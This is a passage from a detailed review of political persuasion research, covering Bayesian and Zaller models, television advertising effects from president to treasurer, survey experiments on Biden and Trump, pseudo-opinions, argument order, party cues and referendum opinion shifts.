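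In the Bayesian illustration, the unsure person has reached 72.5 after three messages, and a fourth moves them only 1.5 points. Suppose an experimenter shows this fourth message to one group of such people and not to another. Both groups have already heard the first three, so the experiment gives an effect of 1.5 points, although the four messages together have moved the treated group by 24. Someone who started out sure, and had never heard the message before, would move 1.8 points. An experiment on people like that would give almost the same result, even though they have barely moved in total and earlier messages had already persuaded the unsure group.

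The control group's average can help distinguish the two cases, since it is 72.5 in one and 50 in the other. But a high average does not show that a campaign raised it, because people may have favoured the proposal from the start. To find out, researchers would have to interview people before the campaign begins or run the experiment somewhere it has not reached. Pretreatment hides an effect only if the earlier messages still influence people. If people have returned to 50 and become unsure again, the next message can move them as far as the first one did.

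If a message has a larger effect on an obscure ballot measure than on a presidential race, voters may have been just as easy to influence on the presidential candidates months earlier. A campaign deciding where to spend its last dollar can ignore this possibility, but it matters a great deal to anyone asking how much influence political messages have in total.

### Do some people move further than others?

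Both models imply that the same message should move some people much further than others. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues that in practice, people with very different starting opinions change in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. In a draft of the book, Coppock (2021) reports this pattern across 23 survey experiments, for older and younger people, Democrats and Republicans, and people with more and less education. The typical effect was about five percentage points. Coppock found no backlash, in which a message pushes one group away from its conclusion, in any of the experiments.

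In one of them, participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax, then rated the idea from 1 to 7. A control group rated it without reading anything. The researchers ran the experiment on 860 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and on 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff, journalists and lawyers.

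| Participants | Republicans: effect (standard error) | Democrats: effect (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.54 (0.15) |
| Policy professionals | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.29 (0.20) |

All four groups moved towards the flat tax, which is evidence against backlash. The evidence that they moved by similar amounts is weaker. On Mechanical Turk, the effect on Republicans was twice the effect on Democrats, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In both parties, policy professionals, who presumably knew more about tax, moved about half as far as the Mechanical Turk workers. The gap averages 0.43 points across the parties, with a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.83. This is roughly what the Bayesian model predicts, although the professionals also differ from the Mechanical Turk workers in ways other than knowledge.

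Similar effects across parties are consistent with the Bayesian model. Gerber and Green used it to predict that Democrats and Republicans with equal prior information and equal trust in a source should move in the same direction by about the same amount. They found this pattern in presidential approval from the 1950s to 1988, when yearly changes among Democrats and Republicans had a correlation of 0.77. Similar movement by people who differ in how much they know about the question would count against the model. Coppock's comparison by education comes closest to testing this, but many highly educated people know nothing about their state's ballot measures.

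Exactly parallel movement would be a puzzle for the simplest Bayesian model. If a message points to 80 and everyone gives it a weight of one half, an opponent who starts at 30 moves 25 points and a supporter who starts at 70 moves only 5, so their views should converge. In the flat-tax experiment, the two parties moved further apart, because Republicans were more favourable to begin with and also moved further. Democrats may have moved less because they were more certain or because they trusted a Republican senator less.

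The absence of backlash is a more serious problem for Zaller's model, because it allows attentive people to react against messages they dislike. But Coppock sets aside messages whose main content is a party or group cue, and survey experiments remove differences in reception. The experiments therefore leave out much of what Zaller thought made people respond differently. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist John Sides asked how often persuasive messages in real politics reach people without party or group cues. Diana Mutz pointed out that the information in a message may be new to some people and not to others, which would also make their responses differ.

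### Telling the explanations apart

Without limits on what people may believe about a source, Bayes' rule can fit any result. Coppock's 2019 draft gives the example of a sceptic who puts the chance that climate change is real at 1%, and who thinks scientists would report warming with a probability of 99% if it were real and 98% if it were not. A new report of warming raises that estimate only to 1.01%. Someone with the same distrust who started at 50% would only reach about 50.3%, so distrust can block persuasion even when a person is unsure. A useful test of the effect of prior knowledge has to hold trust in the source constant and change only what people know.

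One suitable experiment would use an unfamiliar ballot measure and ensure that participants read the persuasive message. Before the message, researchers would randomly assign participants to receive a balanced briefing that doesn't mention the parties, only the parties' positions, or nothing. Each group would need its own control group that never sees the message. The table gives the expected change in the message's effect compared with people who got nothing beforehand.

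| Information before the message | Bayesian updating | Zaller's model | Parallel updating, taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced facts and arguments | Smaller effect in both parties | No change | Little change |
| The parties' positions | Smaller effect for people who treat their party's position as evidence | Smaller effect mainly when a person's own party opposes the message | Similar effect in both parties |

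A short quiz and a question about how certain people feel, both given before the message, would show whether the briefing had worked. The briefing would also have to be balanced, because a one-sided version would itself persuade people and leave the message less room to change their views.

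## Advertising for lesser-known candidates: evidence for and against

General-election ballots show each candidate's party in races for both president and state treasurer, but voters know far less about the candidates for treasurer. Comparing the effects of advertising across such offices is therefore a rough test of whether people are easier to persuade when they know less about the candidates but still see a party label. If the label alone blocked persuasion, advertising should have as little effect in a treasurer's race as in a presidential one.

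### Television advertising from president to treasurer

In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw studied more than 4,500 general-election contests between 2000 and 2018. These included five presidential elections, 331 Senate races, 226 races for governor, 3,859 for the House and 237 for other state offices, such as attorney general and treasurer. For each county, they counted how often advertisements for the Democrat aired on broadcast television in the last two months of the campaign, subtracted the count for the Republican, and estimated how the Democrat's vote share changed with this difference.

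Campaigns may advertise most where they already expect to do well. If so, a simple comparison of counties would overstate the effect of advertising by including votes the party would have won anyway. The researchers dealt with this in two ways, one of which was to compare each county with itself in other years, after removing anything that affected the whole state in a given year, such as an unusually strong candidate.

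Their second method compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a border between television markets. Indiana County and Cambria County in Pennsylvania are both largely rural, and about 58% of voters in each chose Mitt Romney in 2012. But Indiana County belongs to the Pittsburgh market and Cambria County to the Johnstown-Altoona market, so their residents see different amounts of advertising. A campaign that buys time in Pittsburgh is mostly interested in the city, so the difference in advertising between the two counties is close to accidental. The researchers also found that future advertising did not predict current results, as it would have if campaigns were following the votes.

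These precautions reduce the estimated effect for president from 0.158 points of vote share per 100 extra airings, in a comparison that allows only for the year, to 0.018 in the strictest border comparison. The table shows the border results for every office. Its last column shows the estimated effect of moving from an unusually large advertising disadvantage to an unusually large advantage, a change of six standard deviations.

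| Office | Average airings per county, both parties | Effect of 100 extra airings, in points (standard error) | Effect of a very large swing in advertising (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 2,780 | 0.018 (0.005) | 0.5 |
| Senate | 2,990 | 0.038 (0.007) | 1.0 |
| Governor | 3,270 | 0.055 (0.010) | 1.35 |
| House | 690 | 0.084 (0.022) | 0.9 |
| Attorney general | 535 | 0.192 (0.031) | 1.6 |
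| Treasurer | 160 | 0.352 (0.056) | 1.5 |

An extra airing helps a candidate for treasurer nearly twenty times as much as it helps a candidate for president. But campaigns for treasurer air very few advertisements, so the difference is much smaller in practice. Over the range of advertising imbalances between candidates that actually occur, advertising shifts about three times as large a share of the vote in a treasurer's race as in a presidential one.

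The number of advertisements in a race can't explain why each extra one has less effect in presidential campaigns. As the table shows, candidates for the Senate and for governor air slightly more advertisements than presidential candidates do, yet each extra airing has two to three times the effect. Both differences in effect are larger than chance would easily produce. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw also found little sign of diminishing returns except at very high volumes. However, voters hear far more about presidential candidates from the news, which might explain some of the difference.

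Voters know less about candidates for lower offices. In the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, 1% of respondents could not rate the presidential candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 20% for Senate candidates and 31% for House candidates. Advertising was also associated with more learning in races where people knew less. For every 100 ad airings in the month before an interview, the share of people unable to say how liberal or conservative the candidates were fell by 0.26 percentage points for the House, 0.12 for the Senate and 0.01 for president.

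Feelings about the candidates followed a similar pattern. A 100-airing advantage for the Democrat was associated with an increase in the Democrat's lead on the 0–100 scale of 0.52 points in House races and 0.23 in Senate races, with almost no change in presidential races. These survey results are correlations. Some of the pattern in learning is also unavoidable, because advertising can hardly teach people to rate a candidate whom 99% can already rate. The differences between offices nearly disappeared when the researchers looked at how close voters felt to the candidates ideologically.

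There is no sign in the border comparison that advertising won votes by bringing a party's supporters to the polls. Advertising did not change the balance of Democrats and Republicans who voted, and advertisements for one office did not help candidates for another, as they would have if they had brought out more of the party's supporters. But many Americans who cast a ballot leave the minor offices blank. An advertisement might lead a loyal Democrat to vote for treasurer instead of skipping that race, and this would look like persuasion in the results because vote share counts only people who voted in the race.

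Offices also differ in more than how well voters know the candidates. People may care more about which party holds the presidency than about which party holds the state treasury, so they may stick to their party more firmly when voting for president. Comparing two candidates in the same race avoids this problem.

### Biden and Trump in 2020

Broockman and Kalla (2022) made that comparison in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* In 2020, voters knew less about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump, but both men had a party label and were running for the same office before the same electorate. The researchers used survey experiments to test more than 400 messages about Biden or Trump. Some messages gave specific facts. Others were vague, and many of these came from real campaigns.

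They wanted to distinguish between two explanations for weak campaign effects. If voters are "intoxicated partisans" who reject anything unwelcome about their own side, messages about either man should fail. If they instead learn from evidence roughly as the Bayesian model describes, messages about Biden should work better, because voters were less sure what they thought of him.

Messages about Biden had much larger effects. According to Slow Boring's *What's better than calling Trump weird?*, this was true of messages both for and against him, while attacks on Trump did little even though the researchers tested hundreds. So praise working better than criticism cannot explain the difference. Specific messages also worked better than vague ones, as expected if people respond to new information. Much of the movement came from partisans shifting towards the other party's candidate, which should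 not happen if a party label makes other considerations irrelevant.

Messages that criticised Trump's record in a particular area made people rate him worse in that area, but barely changed their overall opinion of him. This fits the idea that one more fact counts for little against everything a voter already knows about a sitting president. It is hard to explain if partisans simply refuse to believe bad news.

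The experiment also shows that an unfamiliar fact is not enough to change opinions. Someone might never have heard a particular story about Trump and still learn little from it, because they already believed he had made mistakes and had doubtful morals. The effect seems to depend on how settled their overall opinion is. Voters had both less information about Biden and weaker feelings about him, so it is difficult to say whether the experiment is about knowledge or attitude strength. Trump was also the incumbent, so people could judge him by four years of their own experience.

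Some campaign professionals reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when Kamala Harris ran against Trump. Fox News reported that Future Forward, a group supporting Harris, advised in an email that purely negative attacks on Trump's character were less effective than messages that contrasted him with Harris and detailed her plans. This advice is weaker evidence, because such messages add policy and a comparison as well as information about the less familiar candidate. When The Ringer asked Broockman whether campaigns should concentrate on attacking their opponent, he said that people are easier to persuade about things they know less about, but called this a best guess from the available evidence and theory.

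### The archive of campaign tests

Hewitt and colleagues provide a larger comparison between offices. They analysed advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had paid the company Swayable to test. They obtained every experiment that met their criteria, whatever its result, so selective publication cannot have distorted the averages. Every advertisement supported a Democrat or attacked a Republican.

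| Contests | Participants | Advertisements | Effect on vote choice, in points (95% interval) | Effect on favourability, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, down-ballot | 93,969 | 137 | 2.27 (1.60 to 2.94) | 2.62 (2.10 to 3.14) |
| 2020, down-ballot | 101,782 | 189 | 1.18 (0.86 to 1.51) | 1.42 (1.07 to 1.77) |
| 2020, presidential | 302,589 | 292 | 0.85 (0.69 to 1.00) | 0.96 (0.79 to 1.12) |

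In 2020, the average effect was larger in down-ballot races than in the presidential race, as the knowledge explanation predicts. The gap was small, at 0.33 points for vote choice (interval about −0.03 to 0.69, if the two estimates are independent) and 0.46 for favourability (about 0.07 to 0.85). The evidence of a difference is therefore reasonable for favourability and weaker for vote choice. The true effects of presidential advertisements had an estimated standard deviation of 0.34 points, about as large as the gap in vote choice, so a fairly good presidential advertisement worked as well as an average down-ballot one.

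The effect of advertisements differed more between the two years than between the two kinds of office. Down-ballot advertisements had nearly twice the effect in 2018 as in 2020. Some of the 2018 tests took place in primaries, where voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates, and excluding "no opinion" answers may have biased that year's average. Voters in 2018 also had no presidential race to follow. We can't tell from the archive how much each of these contributed, so the high figure for 2018 is poor evidence about how voters' knowledge affects persuasion.

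"Down-ballot" is also only a rough proxy for "unfamiliar". The 2020 group included Georgia's two Senate run-offs, which decided control of the Senate and attracted national attention. If many of the candidates were fairly well known, the archive would understate how much difference unfamiliarity makes.

One of its results counts against the knowledge explanation. Research assistants rated each advertisement on features such as whether it contained new facts and how specific those facts were. If people are persuaded by what they did not know, advertisements with new and specific facts should have done better. Hewitt and colleagues found no such pattern that held across the three groups of contests, and features that seemed to help in one year often made no difference in another. This seems to conflict with Broockman and Kalla's finding that specific messages beat vague ones. But Broockman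 and Kalla wrote their own messages and could make some much more specific than others, while real campaign advertisements differ in many ways at once. The research assistants also may not have known which facts were new to viewers.

### Fifty-nine experiments in 2016

The main evidence that context matters little comes from *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 presidential advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 experiments between March and November 2016. The participants came from a national panel run by the polling company YouGov. In most weeks, they watched one or two campaign advertisements, or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. They then rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and said how they intended to vote.

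Coppock and his co-authors kept the method, the sample and the questions the same for eight months, so only the advertisements and the circumstances changed. When separate studies of primaries and general elections are compared, the method, sample and questions can also differ.

On average, an advertisement moved favourability by 0.049 points on the five-point scale (standard error 0.020) and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points (standard error 0.7). The effects did not differ clearly between Democrats, Republicans and independents, between attacks and positive messages, or between closely fought states and the rest. Advertisements tested in several weeks worked about equally well each time.

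The result that fits the theory worst is that advertisements had a larger effect on favourability during the general election than during the primaries. The difference was 0.12 scale points, with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.25, so any advantage for primary advertisements was probably very small. Voters had less information and weaker party cues during the primaries, so both the knowledge explanation and the party-label explanation predict larger effects then.

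Coppock and colleagues also give a reason to distrust theories built from scattered studies. Only a handful of their 59 experiments produced a statistically significant effect on favourability, including a large negative one in May and a large positive one in October. If journals had published only those, readers might have tried to explain why advertising backfires in spring and works in autumn, although the full set of results shows little more than random variation.

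### Whether the studies conflict

The studies agree closely about presidential advertising. A shift of 0.049 on a 1-to-5 scale is about 1.2 points on a 0-to-100 scale, compared with 0.96 for 2020 presidential advertisements in the archive of campaign tests. For vote choice, the two figures are 0.7 and 0.85. Vavreck, who co-wrote both the 2016 study and the study of television markets, told The New Republic that the effects of advertising are small and fade quickly but can still matter in a close race.

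The 2016 experiments hardly tested whether advertising has larger effects when voters know less, which is the point of apparent conflict. They included no contests for treasurer, governor or Congress, and most of the advertisements were about Trump or Hillary Clinton, who were already famous. The comparison between the primaries and the general election also controlled for which candidate an advertisement was about, so it rests largely on opinions of Clinton and Trump in spring and autumn. The participants were a cross-section of Americans rather than people choosing between candidates of one party, so a Republican who watched an advertisement for Clinton in April could still judge her by her party.

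A few advertisements promoted less prominent candidates. The estimated effect for John Kasich, the governor of Ohio, was 0.18 scale points smaller than for Clinton, whereas the knowledge explanation predicts a larger one. But the standard error is 0.145, so the result is compatible with a substantial difference in either direction.

Imprecision affects the other comparisons too. A study has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference 2.8 times its standard error. The standard error for the gap between the primaries and the general election was 0.067 scale points, so the researchers had a good chance of detecting the gap only if it was at least about 0.19 points. That is almost four times the average effect, and nearly 5 points on the 0–100 scale. The gap in favourability between down-ballot and presidential advertisements in 2020 was less than half a point on that scale, and Hewitt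 and colleagues needed 400,000 participants to detect it.

The comparison of closely fought states with others has the same weakness. Coppock and his co-authors found no clear difference between the two groups, and so suggest that advertising works about equally well however many advertisements people have already seen. But their estimate of the effect on vote choice is 1.7 points lower in the closely fought states, with a standard error of 1.0. This difference is more than twice the average effect. It suggests that advertising works less well where people have already seen a lot of it, although it could easily be due to chance.

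The researchers' results rule out very large effects, but give weaker support to their broader claim that effects vary little. They estimate that the true effects on vote choice average 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points. An advertisement two standard deviations above the average would therefore move vote choice by nearly 5 points, an effect any campaign would want. The researchers decline to conclude that all advertisements work equally well.

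Some of the remaining difference comes from how the outcome was measured. When people answered minutes after watching, down-ballot advertisements were about 1.4 times as effective as presidential ones. In real elections, an extra down-ballot airing was between two and twenty times as effective as an extra presidential one. The gap is wider partly because the real elections included obscure offices. It may also be wider because surveys measure opinion before viewers hear anything else about the race. News and rival messages soon drown out an advertisement about a presidential candidate, while an advertisement about a candidate for treasurer may be the last thing a voter hears about that race.

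The evidence on timing fits this account. Kalla and Broockman found that early contact persuades people, but that the effect fades before the election. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw found no effect on election results from advertisements aired in summer, and about equal effects from those aired in September and October. An experiment that asks for opinions immediately would miss this fading, which may be why the same advertisement seemed to work as well in spring as in autumn 2016. In the campaign archive, effects on favourability shrank as the election approached, but effects on vote choice did not, so timing may matter less for votes than for how people feel about a candidate.

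A party label therefore does not prevent persuasion when voters know little about the candidates. The best evidence comes from two comparisons. An extra airing of an ad moves more votes in races for governor than for president, despite a similar amount of advertising, and messages about Biden worked better than messages about Trump in the same race. Neither comparison separates the effect of knowing little from the effect of holding weak opinions, and the first does not rule out low salience either. The label may still limit the size of the effect. Even a very large swing in television advertising moved the vote for treasurer by only about 1.5 points, while a single mailed guide moved votes on Oregon's ballot measures, which had no party labels, by about 1.75 points. Television and mail are too different for this to be a proper test, but the difference is what we would expect if knowledge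 and the party label both matter.

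## Low-salience and new issues: weak opinions, first arguments and party cues

A voter who has never heard of the candidates for treasurer can still choose by party. On an unfamiliar policy question, voters may have no party cue to follow, and many won't have thought about the subject until an interviewer asks them about it or they see it on a ballot. A message may then give them a first opinion rather than change an existing one.

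### Answers made up on the spot

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers to policy questions two years apart had correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.5, yet the overall shares for and against hardly moved. If people had changed their minds, the changes in each direction would have had to cancel out almost exactly.

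Converse thought random answers were more likely, because answers four years apart were typically as closely related as answers two years apart. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15% of people switch sides every two years. Then 85% give the same answer after two years, but only about 75% after four. Suppose instead that 40% of people have fixed opinions and the other 60% toss a coin each time. Then 70% give the same answer, however long the gap between interviews. Converse's data looked like the second case. On this view, many people had no real opinion and answered to oblige the interviewer.

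In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they favoured repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which the researchers had invented. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did so if the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Some researchers have attributed unstable survey answers to vague questions, and Zaller attributed them to the changing mix of considerations that come to mind. Either could be true of some questions, but neither explains how people can have opinions about an act that does not exist.

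Random answers make a persuasion effect harder to detect, but they cannot produce one by themselves, because they are equally common in the treatment and control groups. But people with no opinion may take their answer from the message they have just read. If a third of respondents have no opinion, and a message raises support among them from 50% to 80%, average support rises by 10 points even though nobody has abandoned an earlier view. How much this matters depends on when people have to decide. An answer improvised in a survey may be gone a week later, but a voter who reads a campaign leaflet while filling in a postal ballot can cast a vote based on an improvised answer.

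A low number of "don't know" answers does not show that opinions are real. For *The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns*, Petitpas and Sciarini (2025) interviewed a different set of people on each of the last forty days of four ballot measure campaigns. Two of the measures were Californian proposals from 2022 to legalise sports betting, in Native American casinos (Proposition 26) and online (Proposition 27). The others were Swiss votes from 2023 on a climate law and a minimum tax for multinational companies. The researchers asked people whether they agreed with six arguments about each measure. By the end of the campaign, respondents answered "don't know" to fewer than one of the six on average, even on the technical question of corporate tax.

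Many of these answers had little connection with how people voted. On Proposition 26, only 38% of respondents voted, or planned to vote, the way their views on the arguments implied. The test was strict because it counted people with evenly balanced views as inconsistent. But 60% of respondents met the same test on Proposition 27, so strictness cannot be the only reason for the low figure on Proposition 26.

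### Important and unimportant issues

If weak opinions make people persuadable, messages should shift opinion more on issues that people care little about. Most tests of this idea use frames, which present an issue by emphasising one consideration over others. In a well-known experiment, people who read an editorial about free speech were more willing to let a hate group hold a rally than people who read one about public safety.

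Lecheler, de Vreese and Slothuus (2009), in *Issue importance as a moderator of framing effects*, ran two experiments with 1,821 participants in total. News frames had large effects on an issue of low importance and none on an issue of high importance. The weak-opinion explanation predicts this, but researchers can randomly assign frames but not an issue's importance. Issues also differ in how much people know about them, how much news coverage they have had and whether the parties disagree. With so few issues, any of these differences could account for the result.

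In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel, Hainmueller and colleagues (2015) studied, by contrast, a highly salient question. In November 2010, Swiss voters decided on an initiative to deport foreign residents automatically if they committed certain crimes. The right-wing Swiss People's Party had proposed it as a public safety measure and paid for an expensive campaign. The Social Democrats opposed it on human rights grounds. About four weeks before the vote, every voter had received an official leaflet with both sides' arguments. Turnout was 53%, compared with an average of 44% over the previous two decades.

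In the last week of the campaign, the researchers telephoned 914 voters. Some heard an argument for or against the initiative, some heard which party supported or opposed it, some heard both, and a control group heard neither. The table gives the effects on support, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Standard errors are about 5 points for all voters, 5 to 6 for People's Party supporters and 7 for Social Democrats.

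| What voters heard | All voters | People's Party supporters | Social Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for | +2 | +1 | −9 |
| Party in favour | +1 | +7 | −10 |
| Argument and party, for | +3 | +6 | −9 |
| Argument against | −2 | 0 | −13 |
| Party opposed | 0 | −1 | −11 |
| Argument and party, against | −1 | −4 | −10 |

The averages for all voters are close to zero. Bechtel and his co-authors also describe them as fairly precise, but a standard error of 5 points gives an interval of about 10 points either side. With the three groups on each side combined, people who heard the case for the initiative were about 3 points more favourable than people who heard the case against, with a narrower interval of roughly −3 to 9. The experiment therefore rules out very large effects, but not effects of the size that Kalla and Broockman found for American ballot measures.

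The researchers also conclude that messages of either kind pushed partisans towards their own party's position, but the evidence for this is weak. Every estimate for the Social Democrats comes from a comparison with the same small control group. If that group happened to include an unusually large share of people who liked the initiative, all six estimates would be negative whatever the messages did. This seems quite likely, because Social Democrats in the control group gave the initiative an average of 47 points, almost the same as the control group's overall average of 48, even though their party was leading the opposition. When the messages are compared with each other, Social Democrats were 2 points more favourable after hearing the case for the initiative than after hearing the case against, and People's Party supporters were 6 points more favourable. Both differences are in the direction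 of the argument people heard, though neither is precise.

Bechtel and colleagues offer two explanations for the small average effects. Voters may have already heard the arguments and changed their minds earlier in the campaign, or they may have had firm views on immigration from the start. They think recent work supports the second explanation, but their experiment can't distinguish between the two because it began in the last week of the campaign.

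A smaller piece of evidence concerns *welcoming ordinances*, local policies in American towns meant to help immigrants feel safe, for instance by limiting what the police do to enforce immigration law. In *Null effects of framing welcoming ordinances*, researchers gave people justifications for these policies that they expected to be new to most people. Support did not change significantly, either overall or in the subgroups where the researchers expected the largest effects. One possible reason is that people were already familiar with immigration as an issue. People can use an opinion about a broad subject to judge a proposal they have never heard of, so they may not be undecided even when the proposal is new.

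In observational studies, random answers from uninformed people can look like persuasion. Bechtel and his co-authors cite research by Hanspeter Kriesi on a Swiss proposal to tax trucks, in which people who knew less about politics changed their opinions more often during the campaign. They may have been easier to persuade, but people who answer at random also change their answers often, so the same pattern would appear even if no message had persuaded anyone.

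### The first argument and the last

In most experiments, participants hear one message and answer right away. On a real issue, people hear one side, perhaps read more about it, and later hear the other side. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) tested how much the period between the two sides matters in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*.

The 547 participants, students at Northwestern University and other people from the area, attended four weekly sessions on whether the government should provide health insurance for everyone. In the first week, some read two articles in favor, about inequality in health care, and others read two articles against, about the cost. In the fourth week, each group read two articles from the other side.

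In the two weeks between, one set of participants read only about unrelated subjects. Another set read four more articles each week that repeated the first argument. A third set had 15 minutes each week to read anything or nothing from a list of 35 articles on health care and other subjects. The table gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7. The control group, which read nothing about health care, stayed at about 4.9.

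| Weeks two and three | Supportive articles first: week one → week four | Opposing articles first: week one → week four |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated articles | 5.43 → 4.47 | 3.75 → 5.35 |
| First argument repeated | 5.63 → 5.40 | 3.50 → 3.82 |
| Free choice of articles | 5.56 → 5.19 | 3.74 → 3.95 |

Participants who read nothing relevant in between finished on the side of the argument they had read last. Those who could choose their own reading stayed close to the first argument. By the fourth week they had all read the two assigned articles from each side, but the group that began with the supportive articles was still 1.24 points more favourable than the group that began with the opposing ones, or about 21 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the simplest Bayesian model, the order of equally strong arguments makes no difference, so neither result fits it.

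Druckman and colleagues attribute the lasting effect of the first argument to selective reading. People who started with the supportive articles chose about one more supportive than opposing article each week, and people who started with the opposing articles did roughly the reverse. They also became more certain of their opinions and rated the later counter-argument as less effective. People who started with one article from each side made balanced choices.

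But selective reading can't easily explain the whole effect. Over two weeks, it gave participants a surplus of only about two articles on one side, while those who had the argument repeated read eight. Yet the final gap between the groups was almost four-fifths as large as with repetition. The articles people chose in the third week were also only weakly related to their final opinion after controlling for their first opinion. Perhaps returning to the subject makes people surer of whatever they already think. People who had begun with both sides also became more certain, whether they chose their own articles or read more from each side, although their average opinion did not move.

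Health care was a prominent subject at the time, soon after a fierce debate about it. Most participants still knew little about the new law, and the average score was one correct answer to four factual questions. So the first argument can have a lasting effect on people who know little, if they are interested enough to read more. Druckman and his co-authors expect different results on less prominent issues, because people with weak opinions rarely look for information. If so, it is better to go first on a new issue that fills the news, but last on an obscure one.

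Other studies suggest that the last argument more often has the advantage. Chong and Druckman ran a similar experiment on limits to urban sprawl but gave participants no further reading. Most people ended up agreeing with the latest argument, except those who had formed strong opinions after the first one. In *Framing Politics*, a news frame competing with others also had its strongest effect when it came last, though less so among people who knew more about politics.

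A study of a real campaign offers some evidence that first impressions affect later reading. In May 2010, researchers showed 48 Illinois voters a version of the website of one of two candidates for Congress. Five months later, 57% of those who had seen the Democrat's site said they had looked for more information about her, compared with 24% of those who had seen the Republican's. For the Republican, the figures were 68% among those who had seen his site and 9% among those who had seen hers. People who had looked for more about the candidate they first saw also changed their voting intentions less. However, the sample was tiny, the reading was self-reported, and people who already liked a candidate may have been more likely to read on and less likely to change their voting intentions.

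The health care experiment also has a result that fits poorly with the idea that new arguments are the most persuasive. Before it began, the researchers examined 387 *New York Times* articles on health reform and found the cost argument in 73% and the inequality argument in only 6%. In the first week, the cost articles moved people about 1.2 points away from the control group and the inequality articles about 0.6, though the inequality articles should have had more effect if people had already absorbed the familiar argument. A separate group had rated the two arguments as about equally effective. The comparison is imperfect because participants began on the favourable side of the scale, which left more room to move down than up. Still, it gives no sign that hearing an argument many times makes people resistant to it.

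### When a party takes a side

People with weak opinions are open to both arguments and party cues. Someone with no view on a minimum tax for multinational companies may adopt their party's view as soon as they learn what it is. Opinions on a new issue could therefore be easy to influence only until the parties choose sides.

Experiments disagree on whether party cues outweigh policy information. When Boudreau and MacKenzie gave voters substantial information that contradicted their party's position on a ballot proposal, the voters moved away from that position. Barbieri and colleagues found that party cues outweighed policy information during a Californian campaign. The cues had the most influence on people with weak opinions and strong party ties. Petitpas and Sciarini, who review both studies, also describe Swiss research in which voters gradually brought their views on the arguments into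 line with their party's position. A party can therefore influence a vote in two ways, by recommending how to vote and by changing which arguments seem convincing.

A party cue works only on people who receive it, and many voters never received one on the four measures that Petitpas and Sciarini followed. The table covers respondents who felt close to a party.

| Measure | Parties' positions | Knew their party's position by the end | Voted in line with their party | Result |
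|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss climate law | Five of six main parties in favour | About 80% | 71% | 59% yes |
| Swiss corporate tax | Most in favour, Socialists against, Greens neutral | Just over 50% | 59% | 79% yes |
| Proposition 27 | Both parties against | Under 50% | 63% | 82% no |
| Proposition 26 | Republicans against, Democrats neutral | Under 50% | Not meaningful | 67% no |

The campaign over the two Californian proposals cost about $400 million, making it the most expensive initiative campaign in the state's history. Interest groups that wanted control of the betting market paid for it, and the parties played a minor role. Heavy advertising can therefore make a question prominent without people learning where their party stands. Swiss parties campaign much more actively, but even in Switzerland the share of people who knew their positions ranged from about half to four-fifths.

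On Proposition 27, more people voted in line with their party than knew its position. Some may have agreed with their party because they shared its values. Both parties also opposed the proposal, so anyone who rejected it just because it was unfamiliar counted as voting with their party. A match between votes and party positions is therefore poor evidence that people followed a party cue.

Voters can also use cues from groups other than parties. In a study of Californian ballot measures on insurance, Arthur Lupia found that poorly informed voters who knew what the insurance companies wanted voted much like well-informed ones. Voters may therefore have a shortcut even without a party label, such as the position of an interest group they distrust.

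The effect of party cues also varies widely. In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects* (2023), Ben Tappin re-analysed earlier data and ran a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. He estimated that differences between issues alone could produce one-third to two-thirds as much variation as is found across published studies. An experiment on one issue is therefore a poor guide to how strongly people will follow their party on another.

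Familiarity could explain this variation. A party cue should have little effect when people already know their party's position, as in the Swiss deportation vote, and more when the issue is new. Barbieri and colleagues' finding about people with weak opinions fits this explanation. But the parties also tend to disagree most on familiar issues, and people may care more about following their party on those. Tappin's estimate measures how much the effects vary but does not identify the cause.

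Even many more participants would not settle the question if the number of issues stayed the same. With 34 issues, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between familiarity and the strength of cues only if the correlation is about 0.46 or higher. Familiarity would have to account for at least a fifth of the variation, and more once errors in measuring each effect are included. A better test would take one unfamiliar issue, teach a random half of participants about it, and then tell some people in each half where their party stands. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to expect that party leaders can move opinion on a new question, including one about AI, but not to predict by how much.

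### Referendum campaigns and the default towards "no"

Referendums often combine a new issue with unclear party cues. LeDuc (2002), in *Opinion change and voting behaviour in referendums*, notes that the issue may be entirely unfamiliar to many voters, who have to learn about it and look for cues during the campaign. Parties may be internally divided and send conflicting signals. LeDuc argues that voting behaviour is therefore often more volatile in referendums than in elections.

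Opinion changes much less during a campaign when people have already made up their minds. Scots had discussed self-government for a long time before their 1997 referendum on devolution, and the polls barely moved during the campaign. Irish polls had favoured abolishing the Senate for years before the 2013 referendum, but the lead disappeared in the final months and voters chose to keep it. Both examples come from *Don't trust your poll lead* (Renwick, 2014). The Irish case shows that a majority can last for years in the polls and still be easy to lose if few people have had a reason to think about the question.

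These shifts tend to go against change. Renwick extended LeDuc's data to 34 referendums held between 1980 and 2013, and compared polls taken up to a month before the vote with the results. Support for "yes", which almost always meant change, fell in 23 of them and rose in 11. The falls totalled thirteen times as much as the rises, so the average fall was about six times the average rise.

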